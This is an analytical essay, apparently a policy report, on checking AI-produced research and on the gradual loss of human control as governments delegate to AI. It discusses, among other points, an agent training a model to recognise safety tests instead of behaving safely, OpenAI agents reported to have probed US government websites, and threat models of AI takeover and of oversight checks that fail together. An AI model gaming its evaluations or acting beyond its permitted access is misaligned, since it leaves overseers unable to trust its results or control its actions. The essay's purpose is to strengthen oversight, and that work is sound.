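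OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof of a result in quantum physics while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This may spare other researchers from studying a faulty proof, but it also means that only five people can look for errors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish such a proof clearly labeled as unverified, unless release could be dangerous.

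### Experiments and data

No program can check a laboratory result the way Lean checks a proof. Each kind of research needs its own check, and each check leaves something open:

| Work | Main check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the formal statement | Translation, novelty and importance |
| Experiment | Replication by another laboratory | The effect appears again | Why it happens, and whether it holds elsewhere |
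| Data analysis | Open code and a rival analysis | Others can recompute the result, and it survives other reasonable choices | Errors in the original data |

A replication should use separate measurements as well as separate samples. Ding and colleagues recount that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. A second robot using the same identification software could have repeated any mistake. Simulations also can't fully replace real experiments. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulator, so they recommend using simulations to screen ideas before real experiments.

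An AI agent can analyse the same data in many ways in an afternoon. Suppose it is testing whether an exercise programme reduces back pain, and it faces five choices with two options each, such as whether to include patients over 70. That makes 32 possible analyses. If the programme does nothing and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 81% if the analyses were independent. Because they overlap, the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

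If the agent's operator publishes only the code for the successful analysis, others can reproduce it but won't know about the other 31 analyses the agent ran. The operator should therefore publish a log of every analysis. A rival team should also receive the raw data and the question, and choose its own method before seeing the agent's.

### Rules for authors, reviewers and funders

Someone has to be responsible for errors in published research. Many medical journals do not accept AI systems as authors because these systems cannot take responsibility for a paper. For an earlier set of proofs, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argued that naming human authors would misrepresent work that AI had generated, and the company itself took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. This approach is honest about who did the work, but readers also need a named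 person who can answer questions about each result.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that authors disclose what AI and people each did at every stage, and distinguish the references they read and understood from those they only consulted. Software can check that the disclosure is complete but not that it is true, so reviewers should be able to ask for the agent's logs.

Peer review is too unreliable to be the only check on research done by AI. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This inconsistency makes it easy to get weak work accepted by submitting many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming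 the decisions are independent. Heidari and Mohseni would limit how many papers each author may submit. Developers who cite an acceptance as evidence of their system's ability should also report how many papers it submitted.

Funders can act earlier because they control the money. Heidari and Mohseni want applicants to submit an AI-use plan that explains which stages will use AI and how the team will keep understanding and directing the work. A funder could check the plan halfway through the project and hold back the last payment until the team had deposited its data, code and logs. The grant should also cover replication, since few researchers will do it unpaid.

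Automated laboratories need approval before an experiment starts, because an escaped organism cannot be recalled. Many universities already have biosafety committees that review work with modified organisms. A committee cannot meet each time an agent adjusts an experiment overnight, but it can approve a fixed range of organisms, materials and procedures. The laboratory's equipment should block anything outside that range, even if the agent gives a good reason. A biosafety officer should also be able to stop the machines without using the agent's software.

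Research managers may also have to oversee hundreds of studies at once. Pal and Mueller built a tool for this, AIMC, and tried it on 103 papers by FARS. It groups papers by topic and shows how the topics change over time and which weaknesses tend to occur together. Low-scoring papers more often made poor comparisons with existing methods, left out related work and did too little statistical testing. A manager who saw this could change the instructions for all future studies instead of correcting papers one at a time.

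But the scores came from an automated reviewer, so experts still need to read a random sample of the highly rated papers, as they would when AI audits benefit decisions. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a way to direct experts' attention and do not claim it validates results.

### When AI does research on AI

An error in AI research may change the software that checks later studies, whereas an error in a study of back pain does not. If an agent trains a new model badly, that model may later design experiments, review papers and help people monitor other AI systems. For example, an agent told to improve a model's safety scores might train it to recognise the tests rather than behave safely. The scores would rise, and the people relying on them would trust the model more.

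Agents already take part in this work. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page safety document did not mention Sol's contribution. An outside reader would not have known to ask which choices Sol had made.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models were used to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

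OpenAI said in its September post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

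These measures can't show which company has automated more, because one is a share of work and the other is a threshold of ability. Neither measures how well people supervise the systems. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while researchers examined every important choice, or while they approved whatever it proposed. It would be more useful to know how often researchers reject an agent's plan, how many planted errors they catch, and which training decisions no person has reviewed.

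Companies have a commercial reason to describe their own oversight favourably, so outside access matters. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slowing AI development and committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September both companies and four others signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

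To be effective, such evaluators need to see training plans and logs before a company acts on the results, and to keep some tests secret from both its staff and its AI agents. They should be free to publish their concerns, except for dangerous details and genuine trade secrets. A public body should choose and pay them, as with auditors of government systems, but the money should come from fees charged to the companies.

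### What each check costs

Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are correct. Its experiments confirm 80% of the correct ideas and mistakenly confirm 5% of the other 900. It will report 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of its findings are wrong. Checking these findings delays the correct ones as well as the false ones.

If another laboratory independently repeats all 125 positive experiments with the same error rates, it will confirm 64 of the correct findings and only about two of the false ones. The share of wrong findings falls to about 3%. But this takes 125 more experiments, and 16 correct findings fail the second test. If one of those findings was that a drug works, patients may wait years for it.

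Replicating everything would therefore waste money and time. A chemist who would lose only an afternoon to a false finding can test the idea herself, but a second trial is much easier to justify when a health service would give the drug to a million people. In mathematics, the proofs that OpenAI announced on 26 October show that the formal check can be quick. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, the model disproved the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October and had a Lean version the next day. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that takes far less time than reading a long proof line by line.

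Developers of AI systems have a stronger reason to accept delay when a result would change how they train their next model. A week of outside review may reduce a company's lead and postpone a model that would speed up medical research. But if a flaw gets into the new model and the company uses that model to check its successors, people may find the flaw much harder to detect later. The company should at least keep an older model and a set of tests that the new model did not help make, so that its researchers can compare the new model with something independent.

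## Watching for a gradual loss of control across society

Governments can also lose their independent points of comparison one department at a time. Suppose a country hands 40 public services to AI over fifteen years, and each service passes every test for delegation when its turn comes. The tax office could return to human work within three months by borrowing trained staff from the benefits office, and the benefits office plans to borrow from the tax office in the same way. Either plan would work if only one office had automated, but once both have, neither has trained staff to lend.

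The bodies that oversee these services change as well. The appeals tribunal starts using software to summarise evidence, legislators use it to read audits, and colleges stop training caseworkers because nobody hires them. Parliament voted for every step and could reverse any one of them, but it may be unable to reverse all 40. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a similar pattern for a hypothetical superintelligent authority. Legislatures see it do well in one area and sensibly give it another. Every delegation is democratic, but human institutions end up with little left to decide.

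### Why states need people, and what happens if they stop

The best-known account of where this could lead is gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without this need. Applied to the state, the argument runs roughly as follows:

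1. States answer to people partly because they need their taxes, labour and cooperation.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, states need people less.
3. Competition rewards the governments and companies that delegate most.
4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one spreads to the others.
5. People may eventually be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and unable to recover that power.

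Kulveit and colleagues start from the work of the historian Charles Tilly, who linked responsive government to rulers' need for their subjects. A state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, are the main example of what happens when this need weakens. Their governments can do without taxpayers' consent and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a democracy funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would come to resemble a rentier state.

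People also have influence as workers and customers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, the income from it would go to whoever owned the systems, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Competition makes the gradual loss of control hard to stop. A company whose managers review every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human officials may fear falling behind a rival. Expectations can speed up the loss. When students avoid professions they think AI will take over, fewer people are able to do the work, and the case for automating it gets stronger.

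Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and the public can work against people as well as protect them, so the state may not protect people from the economy, and voters may not protect them from the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates harmful AI-made content, it gains power over what citizens read.

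In the milder outcome, society would appear successful, with low crime, good services and continued elections. But people would no longer govern themselves, because politicians would choose among options that neither they nor the voters could assess. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

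### How this differs from a coup or a takeover

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a culprit or a clear date, since everyone involved may be acting lawfully and for a sensible reason. A minister might use AI to save money, for example, and a patient might prefer an AI assistant that answers at once. By contrast, there would be a culprit and probably a date in a coup, where a small group seizes power, perhaps with automated security forces, or in an AI takeover, where a system pursuing its own aims escapes human control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

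A gradual loss of control could, however, make a sudden one easier. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. A government that had replaced its soldiers with obedient machines to save money would have removed that obstacle, even if nobody had planned a coup. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, adds that weakened institutions would be worse at coordinating against a catastrophe.

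### Checks that fail together

If one safeguard fails, another may still catch the problem. Few people can follow a central bank's reasoning about interest rates, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint someone else. Rost argues that these checks work independently because the overseers, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. The overseers might be unable to understand the reasoning of an AI system far more capable than they are, assess its answers or tell when to replace it, in which case all the checks would fail for the same reason.

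If three checks each miss 20% of serious mistakes independently, only 0.8% of those mistakes get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the checks all depend on the same ability to judge the system, and so miss the same mistakes, 20% get through, and a fourth check of that kind would not help.

This argument is conceptual, and nobody has observed such an authority. One objection is that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions: central banks largely pass on accountability, while the secret COMPAS scores used in sentencing partly fail on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but someone who cares only about results could still reject them. Rost also declares a competing interest as director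 of an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI.

A milder form of the problem can arise without superintelligence, because an auditing tool can already miss the same mistakes as the system it checks. Rost's suggestions include having several AI systems with different objectives check each other, and limiting delegation to areas where people can judge a system by its results. The second looks more dependable, because systems trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes.

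### A state that is too strong or too weak

Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about a state that no longer needs its people, but a state can also become too weak to do what its people decide. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines both dangers using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor". Inside the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society or an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect anyone's rights.

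The corridor is narrow because both the state and groups in society keep trying to gain power, and because new technology shifts the balance between them. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, will require changes on a similar scale.

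AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. It could let a government watch everyone cheaply. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million. That is roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. Software could do much of their work at a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of government purchases in China, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

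Companies and private groups with powerful AI could overwhelm public agencies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an agency that receives more AI-written comments on a proposed rule than its staff can read. Even if a real person submitted each comment, officials could no longer infer from a careful, well-argued one that its sender knew or cared much about the subject.

The corridor analysis therefore counts against simply keeping AI out of government, because a regulator that refused to use AI might be unable to supervise companies that used it. A state could also drift in both directions at once, becoming very good at monitoring benefit claimants while losing control over the firms that supply its software.

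### Evidence, models and conjecture

These arguments combine observed facts with guesses about machines that do not exist yet:

| Claim | Status | Basis and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens | Empirical | Studies of oil states, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one |
| Unrest leads officials to buy more surveillance technology | Empirical | Chinese purchasing records, which may not apply to democracies |
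| People lose skills when AI does their work | Partly empirical | Studies of doctors disagree, and there is little direct evidence about officials |
| Institutions pass a point of no return within decades | Modelled | The result depends heavily on the equation chosen |
| Checks fail together when overseers are far less capable | Conjecture | Comparison with today's institutions |
| AGI pushes free societies out of the corridor | Conjecture | Parallels with earlier technologies |
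| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another until they are permanent | Conjecture | Historical examples of parts of the process |

The modelled claim comes from Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper. It represents an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations, *C*, with an equation that amounts to:

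*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *U* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 if they use it. If people delegate every decision and leave their capacity unused, it shrinks by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. In the main scenario, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Under other assumptions, this takes between 8 and 50 years.

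The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never recover. This assumes much of the irreversibility that the paper is meant to demonstrate. The historical check is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention was $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of all federal spending. That would put the whole budget at about $174 billion, but it was actually trillions. These problems make the paper's dates too unreliable for legislatures to plan around.

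### Does being needed protect people?

History gives reasons to doubt that people's influence comes from being needed by those in power. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. Being needed helps people only if they can safely withhold their cooperation. Pensioners have a great deal of political power in many democracies, although few of them work. Votes, courts and organisations can protect people even when the economy does not need them.

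A defender of the thesis could answer that pensioners are safe because today's workers expect to grow old, and that if hardly anyone worked, no such group would protect the rest. That is possible, but it makes the thesis more speculative, because no society has tested whether political rights can survive when so few people work. It seems reasonable to treat economic dependence as one of several sources of influence, and to expect that losing it would matter but not be decisive.

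The record of human rule raises another doubt. People ran the governments that starved and murdered millions in the twentieth century, and officials made the decisions that ruined families in the Dutch benefits scandal. Someone who lives under corrupt police and courts might reasonably prefer software. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human-run states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but reply that these states still relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that a state that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. The collapse often came too late for the victims, but the reply does support the narrower point that a bad government is easier to get rid of if it needs its people.

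A more optimistic critic would say that technology has usually made people better off and that voters would notice if this time were different. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. They also think economic growth could hide people's loss of influence, since they might be getting richer at the same time. Whether AI will leave enough valuable work for people is an empirical question, and the share of income going to labour, which held steady through electrification and computers, is evidence for the optimists so far.

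### AI as another social technology

Some social scientists think the debate relies too much on an imagined AI that can do anything. They compare today's models with markets and bureaucracies, which also coordinate millions of people by simplifying information. A price reduces a product's history to one number, a benefits form reduces a family's life to a few boxes, and a language model condenses a vast body of human writing. Each leaves something out, benefits some groups more than others, and creates problems that people fight over.

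On this view, AI will not simply replace officials, because they do more than carry out orders. They also weigh goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed quickly and creating lasting jobs, and they adjust policy when a case does not fit. AI may also strengthen dictators less than people fear. Local officials who manipulated their statistics to please the capital will learn to influence the AI that assesses them, and a regime that punishes open dissent has little data for predicting it.

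Existing institutions can also slow the change. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to transform government, but they cite a trial in which a tax department acted late and inconsistently on a model's findings because it had no clear process for following up. The model had identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors had confirmed that the firms did not exist.

This is the best reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those of disempowerment, but it is less reassuring about the direction of change. Markets and bureaucracies shifted a great deal of power, and both have always needed people to run them. Governments may also replace people with software that does the job badly, as Australia's did with Robodebt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly say that the failures they describe do not require AI to replace human labour fully.

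### AI on the citizens' side

AI may also give citizens more power. Page argues that it spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, which should help lay people deal with experts and let voters check politicians' claims within seconds. A voter could compare a minister's promise with what he said three years ago. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims.

There is some evidence for this. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. But ordinary internet searches produced similar gains, so AI's main advantage may be convenience. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, examines the expenses claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones.

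These uses answer the worry that citizens will be unable to follow what an AI-assisted government does. But according to Page, the models must serve their users, with enough competition and transparency to stop companies from biasing the answers. Citizens also need someone to act on what they find. Rosie can identify a suspicious restaurant bill, but a prosecutor, a newspaper or the voters must follow it up. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, citizens without leverage would be well informed about decisions they could not change.

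### Indicators a legislature could track

Since nobody can predict how far this will go, a legislature needs to measure whether it is happening. These five indicators cover different parts of the argument:

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions no official can explain | Auditors pick decisions at random and ask the responsible official to justify each one from the file, without the software's explanation | Plausible reasons invented afterwards, and choices made earlier in the design of the system |
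| Time needed to run a service without AI | Switch the AI off in a planned drill and record delays and errors | Whether ministers would dare to do this in earnest |
| Success rate of appeals | Publish how many people appeal, how many win and how long it takes | People who never appeal, and harms too widely spread for anyone to appeal against |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Count the essential services that would stop if one company withdrew | Loss of human control under many competing suppliers |
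| Share of public revenue that comes from people's work and spending | Use existing tax statistics | Influence that people have through votes, courts and protest |

Drills should sometimes cover several services at once. The tax and benefits offices in the imagined country would each pass a separate drill, since each could borrow the other's staff. A joint drill would expose the shortage while there was still time to train more people. Offices may also prepare unusually well for a drill they know about, so most staff shouldn't be told the date. Services such as emergency care would need a simulation instead of a live drill.

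Auditors who track only the success rate of appeals can miss a collapse in the number of people who appeal. Suppose 1,000 refusals lead to 100 appeals, of which 30 succeed. Five years later, 1,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, of which 6 succeed. The success rate is still 30%, but the tribunal now corrects 6 decisions instead of 30. The software may have improved, or claimants may have given up. Auditors can find out which by checking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Sahoo warns that an appeals system can even help hide a loss of control if people trust it because it exists and do not notice that hardly anyone wins.

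To measure how much the government depends on its suppliers, the legislature has to know which underlying model each vendor's product uses. If ten departments each buy software from a different vendor, but eight of the vendors build on the same model, the company that develops it can disrupt 80% of the departments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government which buys such a model also adopts its developer's judgements about what the model should refuse or encourage. If the developer changed those judgements, the change would reach all eight departments without a vote.

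Kulveit and colleagues propose some broader measures, including AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. This measure would be hard to interpret, because most people already struggled to understand tax codes long before AI.

An independent audit office should collect the figures and have people check at least a sample by hand. The legislature should also decide in advance what would make it act, because each year's small decline would otherwise be easy to excuse. For example, it might require a public hearing and a vote on further delegation if any two indicators got worse for three years running.

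### Who set the pace in 2026?

If competition is as powerful as Kulveit and colleagues think, governments should find it hard to slow down even when people are worried. The autumn 2026 debate about pacing AI partly tested this.

Some of the calls to slow down came from the industry itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, ANI reported, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic committed to only the outside evaluators on its own, and using them does not in itself require anyone to slow down. One would expect this if no company wanted to fall behind by pausing first.

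Companies have paused when their own systems alarmed them. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. These pauses show that slowing down is technically possible. But OpenAI decided when to stop and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the public had no direct say in either decision.

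Governments mostly chose not to control the pace of AI development. According to the Associated Press, President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He opted for the voluntary accord with six companies. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, which commit both countries to talk but not to slow down. The British government's September update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced systems. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive legislation. The European Union had already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but did not delay public bodies' use of those systems. New York, by contrast, passed a law on developers of advanced AI, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

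None of this shows that public institutions have lost the ability to choose. An elected president who refuses to slow down is making a choice, and voters can punish him for it. A legislature that voted for a slowdown and could not make it happen would be clear evidence of lost control. These national governments did not try to impose one, so we don't know whether they could.

A parliament may be unable to slow AI development in another country, but it can still control the pace of delegation at home by deciding when its own benefits office uses the resulting systems. Amsterdam's council did this on a small scale when it backed the decision to abandon Smart Check. Abandoning it was fairly easy because the city's investigators had kept doing the work themselves. Suspending a popular system that had run a service for ten years would be harder.
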